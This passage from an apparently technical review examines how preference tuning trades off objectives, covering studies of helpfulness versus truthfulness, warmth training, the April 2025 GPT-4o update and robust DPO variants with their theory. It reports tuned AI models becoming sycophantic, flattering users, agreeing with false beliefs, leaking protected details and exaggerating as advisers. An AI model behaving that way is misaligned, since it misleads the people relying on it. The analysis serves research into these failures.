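Response length has only a small effect in the human ratings, though it could make unrelated qualities appear correlated if raters rewarded long answers on every scale. Its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.085 in HelpSteer2 and 0.195 in HelpSteer. Length can explain a part of the correlation between two qualities equal to the product of its correlations with each, so it accounts for at most 0.085 of the 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness.

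Length matters more in ArmoRM's scores. Wang and colleagues counter this in the model's second stage by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective. They choose the multiple so that the adjusted objective has no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. An experimenter who skips that stage keeps the length bias unless they remove it themselves. If the bias remains, two objectives may appear to improve together only because answers got longer.

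The sign of the bias varies. Tsoi and Dönmez used ArmoRM to score one response per HelpSteer prompt from their own reference model and found a correlation of −0.16 between helpfulness and verbosity.

### Helpfulness against brevity, honesty and truthfulness

Tsoi and Dönmez then tested whether these figures predict the effects of tuning. They used MODPO, a form of DPO that learns from pairs labelled for helpfulness and takes the second objective from a separate reward model. They trained one model for each weighting of the two objectives, starting from 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2 for HelpSteer and Alpaca for UltraFeedback), and used ArmoRM to score the answers to 400 new prompts.

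Their scores give a direct estimate of how much a mixture shift reduces performance. The table weights helpfulness at 0.1 and the second objective at 0.9 for every model. The model tuned on those weights stands in for the matched model. Brevity is one minus the verbosity score.

| Second objective | Untuned | Tuned at (0.8, 0.2) | Tuned at (0.1, 0.9) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.613 | 0.512 | 0.707 | 0.195 |
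| Correctness | 0.606 | 0.661 | 0.674 | 0.012 |
| Honesty | 0.526 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.000 |
| Truthfulness | 0.580 | 0.544 | 0.567 | 0.024 |

Someone who mainly wants short answers would do better with the untuned model than with the one tuned mostly for helpfulness. Shifting the priority to correctness or honesty instead hardly reduces the tuned model's performance. The weights probably caused the loss in brevity, because verbosity rose steadily as helpfulness gained weight.

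Both tuned models score below the untuned one on truthfulness, even though one of them was tuned with 90% of the weight on truthfulness. The wrong weights therefore can't be the main reason for the drop.

Repetition explains much of the measured loss in truthfulness and honesty. The table uses answers that Tsoi and Dönmez generated with a penalty on repeated phrases. Without the penalty, the models tuned for helpfulness and truthfulness wrote 599 to 820 words on average, compared with 234 for the reference model, and roughly 90% or more of their answers repeated a four-word phrase. Their truthfulness scores fell from 0.602 to between 0.419 and 0.507 without the penalty, but only from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574 with it. The penalty also turned a large loss in honesty into a small gain. The same reward model, ArmoRM, scored both sets of answers, so Tsoi and Dönmez can't say whether the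 penalty made the answers more truthful or ArmoRM simply gives repetitive text lower scores.

Even with the penalty, the tuned models wrote more than twice as much as the reference model. Longer answers contain more claims and so more chances for error, which could explain the remaining loss. Among the tuned models, truthfulness falls from 0.574 to 0.543 as the weight on helpfulness rises from 0.2 to 0.8. That decline of about 0.03 is the best available estimate of the weights' own effect, though it rests on one training run per weight. ArmoRM was also trained on ratings in both datasets, so it is not an independent judge.

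Before training, Tsoi and Dönmez expected truthfulness and helpfulness to improve together. Across the reference model's answers, the ArmoRM scores for the two correlated at 0.81. But Tsoi and Dönmez sampled only one answer per question, so this correlation again reflects differences between questions. A developer who wants to predict interference should sample several answers to each question and compare their scores.

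### General preference tuning in older models

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran an earlier test on three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and on Llama-7B, all now small and outdated. They tuned each model on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, first with supervised fine-tuning to imitate the preferred responses, then with DPO or PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm common in the older pipeline) to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. They then tested five qualities that the labels did not score separately.

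| Quality | What the test counts | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Correct answers to questions that invite common falsehoods | Down 25% |
| Stereotyping | Agreement with biased statements | Up 150% |
| Privacy | Leaks of details the user asked the model to protect | Up 12% |
| Moral judgment | Failures to recognise a wrong action as wrong | Down 31% |
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations | Little change |

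Most of the loss in truthfulness and most of the rise in stereotyping came during supervised fine-tuning, before the comparisons had any effect. This suggests that the training data was responsible. The dataset's preferred responses came from an earlier language model, and a model that imitates them can pick up their errors along with their style. Only the privacy result came mainly from PPO and DPO. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the comparisons, especially those for helpfulness, made the models more willing to comply with a user's latest request.

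The two steps had opposite effects on toxicity. In the training data, 5.7% of preferred responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of rejected ones. Imitating the preferred responses raised toxicity slightly, and learning to favour them over the rejected ones lowered it again.

The stereotype and moral tests share a flaw, because a tendency to say "yes" affects the scores on both. A model counts as biased if it answers "yes" when asked whether it agrees with a stereotype. In the moral test, all 983 actions are wrong, and the model succeeds by agreeing that the action is against human morality. A model that had simply become more likely to say "yes" would therefore appear both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suspect that tuning made the models more agreeable, but they offer this only as an explanation for the stereotyping. The moral improvement may also be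 partly an effect of how they measured it.

### Warmth and accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a study in *Nature*, provides better evidence that training for one quality can damage another. The researchers asked GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o itself.

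They gave each model, before and after, 500 questions from each of three tests and 125 from a fourth. Errors rose on all four:

| Test | Increase in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than this average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user showed deference to the model.

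Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often. They wrote shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. The most informative control trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning itself was not the problem.

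The training data did not teach false facts either, if the rewriting worked as intended. Ibrahim and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 messages against the originals. A more likely explanation is that warmth and agreement go together in the models' pretraining text, so training toward one also brings out the other. This is an extreme case of mixture weights, because the training rewarded warm style and gave no separate credit for correct answers.

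The study used supervised fine-tuning, which has no preference labels and, in this study, had no penalty for moving away from the original model, so its numbers don't transfer directly to preference tuning. The direction of the effect should still carry over. If raters reward warmth, and the warmer of two answers tends to be the more agreeable one, preference tuning will make agreement more common even when the user is wrong. Labels that also reward accuracy would counteract this. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding both but did not test it.

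They also produced a weaker and less consistent version of the effect without training, by telling the models in the prompt to be warm. This lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. An instruction to be honest may not reliably reverse such effects. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026) used a standard game from economics to put language models in the role of an adviser whose interests differ from the listener's. The models revealed nearly all the information they had but exaggerated by a steady amount that tracked the adviser's interest. Stressing honesty rather than payoff in the prompt made almost no difference. The experiment tested finished models, so it can't show which part of their training caused the exaggeration.

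### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

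OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen without anyone deciding to lower a weight. If a new signal takes a fifth of the total weight, every older signal loses a fifth of its share. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

The new signal was also a flawed measure of user benefit. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. With a better measure, the same shift in weights might have done little harm.

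OpenAI's tests before release had a similar weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the model. Because the test relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, it was poorly suited to revealing that the signal was misleading. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the user results were good.

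The weights and the measure both appear to have contributed, but the public record doesn't show how much each mattered. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and released no experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a later theoretical paper, suggests that correcting the weights would not always be enough. It analyses an ideal case, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and concludes that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will still reward agreement. The paper derives a correction to the reward but does not test it in training.

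## How does distributionally robust DPO train for an unknown mixture?

A developer who doesn't know the evaluation mixture can prepare for it by training the model to handle data that differ somewhat from the data at hand. Distributionally robust optimization treats this as a game against an imaginary adversary. The developer picks the model's parameters, and the adversary then picks the data distribution on which that model does worst, within a fixed distance of the training data. This distance is called the radius, and the distributions within it form the uncertainty set. A radius of zero gives ordinary training. A larger radius prepares the model for less familiar data, but the model usually performs somewhat worse on familiar data.

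Xu and colleagues applied this idea to DPO in a paper that they released in February 2025 and presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Their objective is

min over θ of [ max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(z; θ)] ]

θ is the model's parameters, and z is one training example, made up of a prompt, two responses and a label. The loss ℓ is the usual DPO loss, −log σ(m), where m is the margin. P₀ is the training distribution, D is a measure of distance, and ρ is the radius.

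The probability of an example under P₀ is the probability of its prompt, times that of its two responses, times that of its label. Changing the mixture weights alters only the last factor, whereas the adversary can alter all three. The training objective doesn't include mixture weights or distinguish between separate objectives, so the method can be used with only pairwise labels, but it has no information about which changes are plausible.

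Xu and colleagues derive two shortcuts for this game, KLDPO and WDPO, which differ in how they measure distance between distributions. The shortcuts are needed because the developer can't simply alternate between worsening the data and improving the model. The adversary's distribution has no parameters to adjust, and the developer has no samples from it.

### KLDPO gives more weight to high losses

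KLDPO measures distance by KL divergence. This is infinite for any distribution that contains examples absent from the training set, so the adversary can only change how much each existing example counts. Let p_i be the example weight of pair i out of n. The adversary maximises the weighted loss, Σ p_i ℓ_i, while keeping Σ p_i log(n p_i) at or below ρ and the weights' sum at one. With a multiplier τ for the first constraint and μ for the second, setting the derivative to zero gives

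ℓ_i − τ(log(n p_i) + 1) − μ = 0, and therefore p_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ)

The closed-form optimum of preference tuning comes from the same calculation, with reward in place of loss and β in place of τ.

In each training step, the program computes the DPO loss of every pair in the batch, turns the losses into example weights, and takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of losses. Suppose a batch has four pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5. The model gives the first pair's label a probability of 82% and the last pair's label 22%. With τ = 0.5, the exponentials of the losses divided by τ are 1.49, 2.23, 4.06 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum, 27.86, gives the weights in the third row of the table.

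| τ | Weight at loss 0.2 | at 0.4 | at 0.7 | at 1.5 | Weighted loss | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 1.23 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.38 |

Ordinary DPO gives each pair a weight of 0.25, for an average loss of 0.70. KLDPO approaches this equal weighting as τ rises, and approaches training on only the highest-loss pair in the batch as τ falls.

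KLDPO strengthens DPO's existing emphasis on pairs the model gets wrong. In this batch, the last pair accounts for 43% of the total gradient with respect to the margins under ordinary DPO, and 84% under KLDPO with τ = 0.5.

In theory the developer chooses a radius, which determines τ. Xu and colleagues instead fix τ, so the radius changes during training. If tuning starts from the reference model, every margin is initially zero and every loss is log 2, or 0.69. The weights are therefore equal, and the first step is identical to a DPO step. The adversary can move the weights away from equal only as the losses spread out. If all four losses in the example were half as large, τ = 0.5 would correspond to a distance of 0.14 instead of 0.51.

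With τ fixed, and with the example weights held constant while the program takes the gradient, each step lowers

τ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓ_i/τ)]

This is a soft maximum, 0.97 in the example, between the average loss of 0.70 and the largest loss of 1.5.

A high loss can have several causes. The label may reflect a minority preference that the model is neglecting, which is the case robust training is meant for. The two responses may be almost equally good, so that labellers split evenly and no model can get the average loss below 0.69. Or the label may be a mistake. KLDPO treats these cases alike because the adversary gives more weight to pairs with high loss, whether or not a better model could reduce it. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) had earlier used robust optimization to handle noisy pairs. It proposed a variant called Dr. DPO, with an extra parameter that controls how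 far training relies on each pair, and argued that ordinary DPO already has some robustness to noise, which depends on β.

### Why the processors have to share their losses

Large models train on several processors at once, each holding only a few pairs. This complicates KLDPO because each pair's weight depends on every other loss in the batch. Xu and colleagues' formula subtracts the average loss before taking the exponential. The subtraction cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one, as long as all pairs share the same average, but the errors can be large if each processor subtracts its own.

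If one processor holds pairs with losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and another holds pairs with losses of 0.7 and 1.5, the local averages are 0.3 and 1.1. At τ = 0.5, the four weights become 0.17, 0.26, 0.10 and 0.47. The third pair now gets less weight than the first, even though its loss is much higher. With one pair per processor, every loss equals its local average, so the weights are equal and KLDPO reduces to DPO.

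Xu and colleagues therefore add a step in which the processors exchange their losses and compute one average. This adds little overhead, since each pair contributes a single number. Their Llama runs used eight processors and batches of 128 pairs.

The adversary still assigns weights within only one batch at a time. The worst pair in an easy batch gets a high weight even if it would be ordinary in the full dataset, and if a batch has many hard pairs, they share the same total weight.

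### Moving a fixed share of the data

A simpler adversary uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. With a radius of 0.2, it can move 0.2 of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. The four weights in the example become 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45, and the weighted loss is 0.96. With a radius of 0.75 or more, the adversary puts all the weight on the pair with the highest loss.

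Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, based robust training on this distance. They address shifts in prompts, such as when a model tuned on everyday chat has to answer reasoning questions. For each batch, a standard optimisation program finds the worst example weights within the radius, and the training step uses the reweighted gradient. They apply this method to DPO and to both stages of the older pipeline. The second stage has no labels, so the method gives more weight to prompts on which the current model gets the least reward after the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

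They trained reward models with different radii, starting from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and using 400,000 pairs. They then measured how often each model scored the better of two responses higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 72.3%. A radius of 0.2 gave 72.9%, a difference within the noise, though accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 66.8% to 71.4%. The average fell to 61.0% at a radius of 0.4 and to 46.4%, worse than guessing, at 1.0.

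Robust DPO tolerated much larger radii. It did best at a radius of 0.4 on one of two unfamiliar test sets and at 0.8 on the other. It also did better on new pairs from the training dataset, with 64.5% at a radius of 1.0 compared with 60.9% for ordinary DPO. Training for other distributions should reduce performance on the familiar one, so at least part of this gain probably comes from something other than robustness to shift. Concentrating on high-loss pairs may simply have been a more effective way to train.

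### WDPO penalises sensitivity to the input

Reweighting can't prepare a model for examples that nobody collected. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats probability as material and measures how far it must move to turn one distribution into another. This lets the adversary replace an example with a slightly different one, with larger changes adding more to the distance.

Searching over all such changes is hopeless, but for small changes a straight-line approximation is enough. Suppose the adversary moves example z_i by a small amount δ_i. Its loss rises by about ∇ℓ_i · δ_i, where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The radius limits the root mean square of the moves to ρ. The most damaging plan is to move each example along its own gradient, and to move it further if the gradient is larger. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average loss then rises by

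ρ · √[(1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓ_i‖²]

The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty on the size of these gradients. A theorem by Rui Gao and colleagues makes this argument precise when the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Xu and colleagues use the same penalty but replace the radius with a hand-tuned coefficient ρ₀.

The penalty trains the model not to let its preference between two responses depend on small changes in the text. But tokens are stored as whole numbers, so text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Xu and colleagues therefore take the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, the first step in the model, which turns each token into a list of continuous numbers. The adversary changes those lists slightly, which might move "cold" toward "flu" or toward a point that corresponds to no word. The label isn't part of the text and doesn't change.

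The gradient itself has a simple form:

∇ℓ = −σ(−m) · β · ∇h

where h is the margin before scaling by β. The model can lower the penalty by making h less sensitive to the input. It can also do so by making σ(−m) smaller, which means fitting the existing label more confidently. The second route adds nothing to robustness, since ordinary DPO pushes in the same direction.

### The dropped square root

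The square root in the penalty covers the whole batch, which again causes trouble when several processors divide the work. A root taken over a handful of pairs on each processor is noisy. Xu and colleagues get around this by dropping the root, which leaves a separate penalty for each pair:

ℓ_i + ρ₀ ‖∇ℓ_i‖²

They justify dropping the square root by saying that √x is smaller than x, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the old one. This is true only when x, the mean squared gradient, is greater than 1. If x is 4, dropping the root raises the penalty from 2ρ₀ to 4ρ₀. If x is 0.04, it lowers the penalty from 0.2ρ₀ to 0.04ρ₀, and the new loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

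A small β makes the condition harder to meet. When the margin is zero, the gradient's length is β/2 times the length of ∇h. For the squared gradient to exceed 1, ∇h must be longer than 20 when β is 0.1 and longer than 200 when β is 0.01. Xu and colleagues used both values of β.

The new penalty can be justified without the inequality by considering an adversary that has no fixed budget but whose gain is reduced by ‖δ‖²/(4ρ₀) when it moves an example by δ. Its best move is 2ρ₀∇ℓ, which gives a net gain of ρ₀‖∇ℓ‖². Without the root, WDPO therefore still trains against an adversary, but one that moves examples further when the gradients are larger, so no single radius describes the whole run.

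WDPO also takes a lot of computation. Ordinary training computes one gradient, with respect to the model's parameters. WDPO first computes the gradient with respect to the input, then computes how that gradient would change if the parameters changed, which requires differentiating through the whole network a second time. Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, because they lacked the computing resources for WDPO.

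### DRO-REBEL learns from the size of the difference

Sharan Sahu and Martin Wells of Cornell University keep the adversary but replace the DPO loss with one that uses the size of the reward difference. Their method, DRO-REBEL, builds on a 2024 algorithm called REBEL. They released the paper, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, in September 2025 and revised it in April 2026.

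REBEL works in rounds. In each round the current model, π_t, writes two responses to every prompt in a new batch, and a reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce the squared error

ℓ = ( (1/η) · [log(π(y₁ | x)/π_t(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x)/π_t(y₂ | x))] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] )²

The first bracket is the change in the log-odds between the two responses since the start of the round. Training pushes this change toward the reward difference times the step size η. In the antibiotic example with a training weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the reward difference is 0.20. With η = 0.01, the value in Sahu and Wells's experiments, the log-odds should rise by 0.002 in one round.

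That is a very small step. The steps add up, but 40 exact rounds (the number in one of their tests) would equal a single tuning run with β = 2.5. That would raise the obliging answer from 50% to 52%, compared with 88% for DPO at the β of 0.1 that Sahu and Wells used. Real training doesn't hit its targets exactly, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, comparing REBEL with DPO at these settings may partly mean comparing light tuning with strong tuning, and a lightly tuned model has less to lose when the mixture changes.

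Sampling new responses in every round keeps the training data close to what the model currently writes, whereas DPO usually learns from a fixed set of responses that the tuned model may no longer write. Each round also re-centres the uncertainty set on the latest batch. The scores still come from the training mixture, however, so the new responses add no information about how other people would weigh the objectives.

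DRO-REBEL applies the adversary to the squared errors. Its KL and Wasserstein versions work almost exactly like KLDPO and WDPO, including the exchange of losses between processors and the dropped square root. But a high loss has a different meaning, because at the start of a round the log-odds haven't changed yet and the loss is the square of the reward difference. The KL adversary therefore gives more weight to pairs in which one response is far better than the other under the training mixture.

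This emphasis is poorly suited to mixture shift. In the antibiotic pair the two objectives favour different answers, so the difference is only 0.20 and the loss 0.04. In a second pair, where one answer leads on both objectives by the same amounts as in the antibiotic pair, the difference would be 0.44 and the loss 0.19. The second pair gets more weight, even though a new mixture can reverse only the antibiotic pair's preference. Which pair gets more weight may change later in the round, as the model fits some pairs better than others.

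### The chi-squared version

Sahu and Wells also add a version with a third kind of reweighting. It measures distance by the chi-squared divergence, which for a batch is the average of (n p_i − 1)². Large weights now cost the adversary more than they do under KL, and the worst-case weights grow in a straight line instead of exponentially:

p_i = (ℓ_i − u)₊ / Σ_j (ℓ_j − u)₊

The plus sign means negative values count as zero. Pairs with losses below the threshold u drop out, and every other pair is weighted in proportion to how far its loss is above u. For the losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5, a radius of 0.5 puts the threshold at exactly zero, so the weights are proportional to the losses, at 0.07, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.54. A larger radius raises the threshold. At a radius of about 1.65 it reaches 0.4, and the two pairs with the lowest losses get no weight.

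The only unknown is u. The program finds it by minimising

u + √[(1 + ρ) · (1/n) Σ (ℓ_i − u)₊²]

This function has a single valley, so a program can find the lowest point by sorting the losses and repeatedly halving the search range. The search takes almost no time compared with a pass through a language model. Each processor collects all the losses before solving the same small problem, so they all get the same u.

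Sahu and Wells print a formula, which they say their program uses, with 2ρ in place of 1 + ρ. A printed ρ of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a true radius of 0.5, and a printed ρ of 0.5 gives the ordinary average loss. Below 0.5, the function has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the threshold u falls. The program would still return an answer, because it tries only a limited list of thresholds, including the losses in the batch. It would always pick the lowest one, so the relative weights of the pairs would no longer depend on the radius. Sahu and Wells leave the values of their robustness settings to their published code.

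### Choosing the settings

Xu and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their settings differ widely between the two:

| Setting | What it controls | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | Price of moving away from the reference model | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| τ (KLDPO) | How evenly the example weights are spread | 0.5 to 1 | 0.005 to 0.1 |
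| ρ₀ (WDPO) | Strength of the gradient penalty | 50 to 100 | 0.005 to 0.01 |

The effect of τ depends on β. A smaller β shrinks the margins, which brings the losses closer together, so τ must also shrink to have the same effect. For example, a pair on which the model's log-odds have moved by 10 in the wrong direction gets more weight than a pair on which the model hasn't moved from the reference. It gets about 3.5 times the weight in the GPT-2 runs with τ = 0.5, and 2.8 times in the 1-billion-parameter Llama runs with τ = 0.05. The larger Llama models used τ = 0.005 or 0.01, and at 0.005 the ratio is about 28,000. A change of 10 isn't extreme, because log-odds between whole responses add up over hundreds of tokens. With τ = 0.005, KLDPO may therefore come close to training on only a few of the worst pairs in each batch.

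The range of ρ₀ is harder to explain. The squared gradient contains β², so the smaller β in the Llama runs should have required a larger ρ₀, yet Xu and colleagues chose one thousands of times smaller. Differences in response length and in the models' embeddings presumably matter more. A ρ₀ that works for one model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

None of these settings translates into a statement such as "safe if the weight on truthfulness rises by 0.3". Developers also can't use the training labels to choose a value, because those labels come from a single mixture. They could compare several values on labels from other plausible mixtures, but they would need separate scores for the objectives to produce those labels. If they had such scores, they could also use them in training.

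## Do the guarantees of robust training cover a change of weights?

Xu and colleagues prove how quickly the parameters tuned by WDPO and KLDPO converge as the training set grows. A developer worried about a change of weights needs to know whether the changed preferences lie inside the uncertainty set, and whether a model trained for that set does well under them. The theorems don't answer either question. When the weights change enough to reverse preferences, the changed preferences lie outside the set, the model does not do well under them, or both.

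### Log-linear models and data coverage

The theorems assume that the language model is log-linear. Each response y to a prompt x has d fixed numerical features, ψ(x, y), and the model gives the response a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)). Training adjusts only θ, whose norm can't exceed B.

A real language model also learns its features. Xu and colleagues write that their analysis extends to smooth neural networks, but the proof requires a loss that curves upward in every direction from a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. Swapping two neurons, for instance, changes the parameters but not the model's outputs, so there is no single set of parameters to converge to.

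The other main assumption is data coverage. Across the data, the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair must vary in every direction by at least a fixed amount λ. For example, if truthfulness were a feature and the two responses in every pair were equally truthful, no number of labels could reveal how much truthfulness matters.

Coverage must hold for every distribution in the uncertainty set, so a larger radius makes the condition stricter. A KL radius of 0.69 allows any half of the data to be discarded, so every half must vary in all directions. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* requires the model's own responses to provide coverage in every round of DRO-REBEL, which probably gets harder as tuning makes those responses more alike.

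### Error and squared error

For WDPO, the theorem states that with probability 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ √(8K² log(2/δ) / (γ²λ²n))

θ̂ is the result of training on n pairs, and θ* is the robust optimum, which minimises the worst-case loss around the true training distribution. K and γ depend only on β and B. The left side is a squared distance that shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the distance itself shrinks only like n^(−1/4). KLDPO has the same rate, with a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

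| Method | Squared error | Error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | d/n | (d/n)^(1/2) | 4 times as much |
| WDPO and KLDPO | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| DRO-REBEL, slower bound | (d/n)^(1/2) | (d/n)^(1/4) | 16 times as much |
| DRO-REBEL, faster bound | d/n | (d/n)^(1/2) | 4 times as much |

The slower rate comes from the method of proof. For ordinary DPO, Xu and colleagues can write down the gradient of the average loss and bound it directly. The worst-case loss involves a maximisation that prevents this, so they first show that the loss on n pairs is within about n^(−1/2) of its true value. They then use the curvature of the loss to turn this into a bound on the squared distance between parameters. The result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that WDPO needs more data than DPO. Xu and colleagues leave a better rate as an open question.

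Sahu and Wells prove the faster rate for the KL and Wasserstein versions of DRO-REBEL, under further technical conditions, and conjecture it for the chi-squared version. Their paper is inconsistent about DPO. In the introduction, they state that the same technique gives WDPO and KLDPO a squared error of order d/n, but later they say they expect this only if the DPO loss can be shown to meet certain conditions. The faster rate is therefore best treated as a conjecture for WDPO and KLDPO.

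Sahu and Wells also point out a gap in the earlier proofs. For parameters chosen in advance, the average loss on n pairs is probably close to its true value. But training uses those same pairs to choose the parameters, so it may pick ones that fit the pairs unusually well. A complete proof has to bound the difference between the average and the true value for all parameters at once. Sahu and Wells do this for DRO-REBEL's slower bound, which then depends explicitly on d and gains a logarithmic factor.

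Even setting that gap aside, the bound for WDPO is too loose to give a developer a usable number. With β = 0.1, B = 1, ten features (d = 10) and 95% confidence, λ can be at most 4/d, or 0.4, because feature vectors have length at most 1. Two parameter vectors of length at most 1 are never more than 2 apart, and the theorem improves on this obvious limit only with about 1.7 million pairs. Raising B to 5 reduces the requirement to about 76,000 pairs. In both cases, the number of pairs required grows at least with the square of the number of features, and language models have thousands of features.

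### What convergence guarantees

These results show that training approaches the robust optimum for whatever radius the developer picked, but none of them compares the tuned model with the matched model. The bound for WDPO depends on the radius only through the coverage constant, so it also holds for a set too small to include any realistic change of weights.

If the evaluation distribution lies inside the uncertainty set, the robust objective guarantees that the model's DPO loss under it can't exceed the worst-case loss that training minimised. But this bound may be as high as 0.69, the loss of the untuned reference model under any set of labels. A bound on the loss over labelled pairs also doesn't translate directly into a score for the responses the model writes.

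The guarantee applies to exact solutions, but the programs that Xu and colleagues ran minimise approximate objectives. Their KLDPO program uses a fixed τ, and their WDPO program omits the square root.

### How far a change of weights moves the labels

Suppose one response scores 2 higher than another on the first objective and 2 lower on the second. With a weight of 0.9 on the first objective, its combined lead is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers it with probability σ(1.6) = 0.83. With the weights reversed, the lead is −1.6 and the probability is 0.17. The table gives three measures of distance from the original label distribution for several new weights.

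| New weight on first objective | Label probability | KL | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 0.66 | 3.16 |

Changing the weights doesn't change the prompts or responses, so the KL divergence for a whole dataset is the average over its pairs. Suppose some pairs conflict as in the example, while in the rest one response leads by the same amount on both objectives, so changing the weights doesn't affect those pairs. Helpfulness and truthfulness favour different responses in about 9% of UltraFeedback pairs. With that share of conflicts, fully reversing the weights gives a divergence of about 0.10. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in 54% of BeaverTails pairs, which gives a divergence of 0.57.

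It is hard to compare these distances with the radii in actual use, because Xu and colleagues report τ instead of a KL radius. If the losses follow a bell curve, the KL adversary moves a distance of

Var(ℓ) / (2τ²)

For the radius to reach 1.06, the losses need a standard deviation of about 1.5τ. That is 0.7 for τ = 0.5, which is at the lower end of the GPT-2 settings, and 0.007 for τ = 0.005, which some of the larger Llama runs used. The radius may therefore have been large enough for a full reversal in the Llama runs, but may often have been too small in the GPT-2 runs.

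Mandal and colleagues got their best reward model with a total variation radius of 0.2. If every pair resembled the example, that radius would cover a fall in the first weight from 0.9 to about 0.64.

The theorem that justifies WDPO's gradient penalty assumes that the radius of the uncertainty set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of preference data. A change in what users want doesn't shrink as the developer collects more data, so with enough data any fixed change of weights falls outside the set.

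### Reweighting labels that vary

A large radius is not enough to cover a change in the objectives' weights, because a KL adversary can only reweight examples that exist. The distances in the table assume that both labels occur. If labellers choose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, about 17% of a large set of pairs like the example will carry the minority label. The adversary can then imitate the reversed mixture, but only by giving each of these pairs about 25 times the weight of a majority pair.

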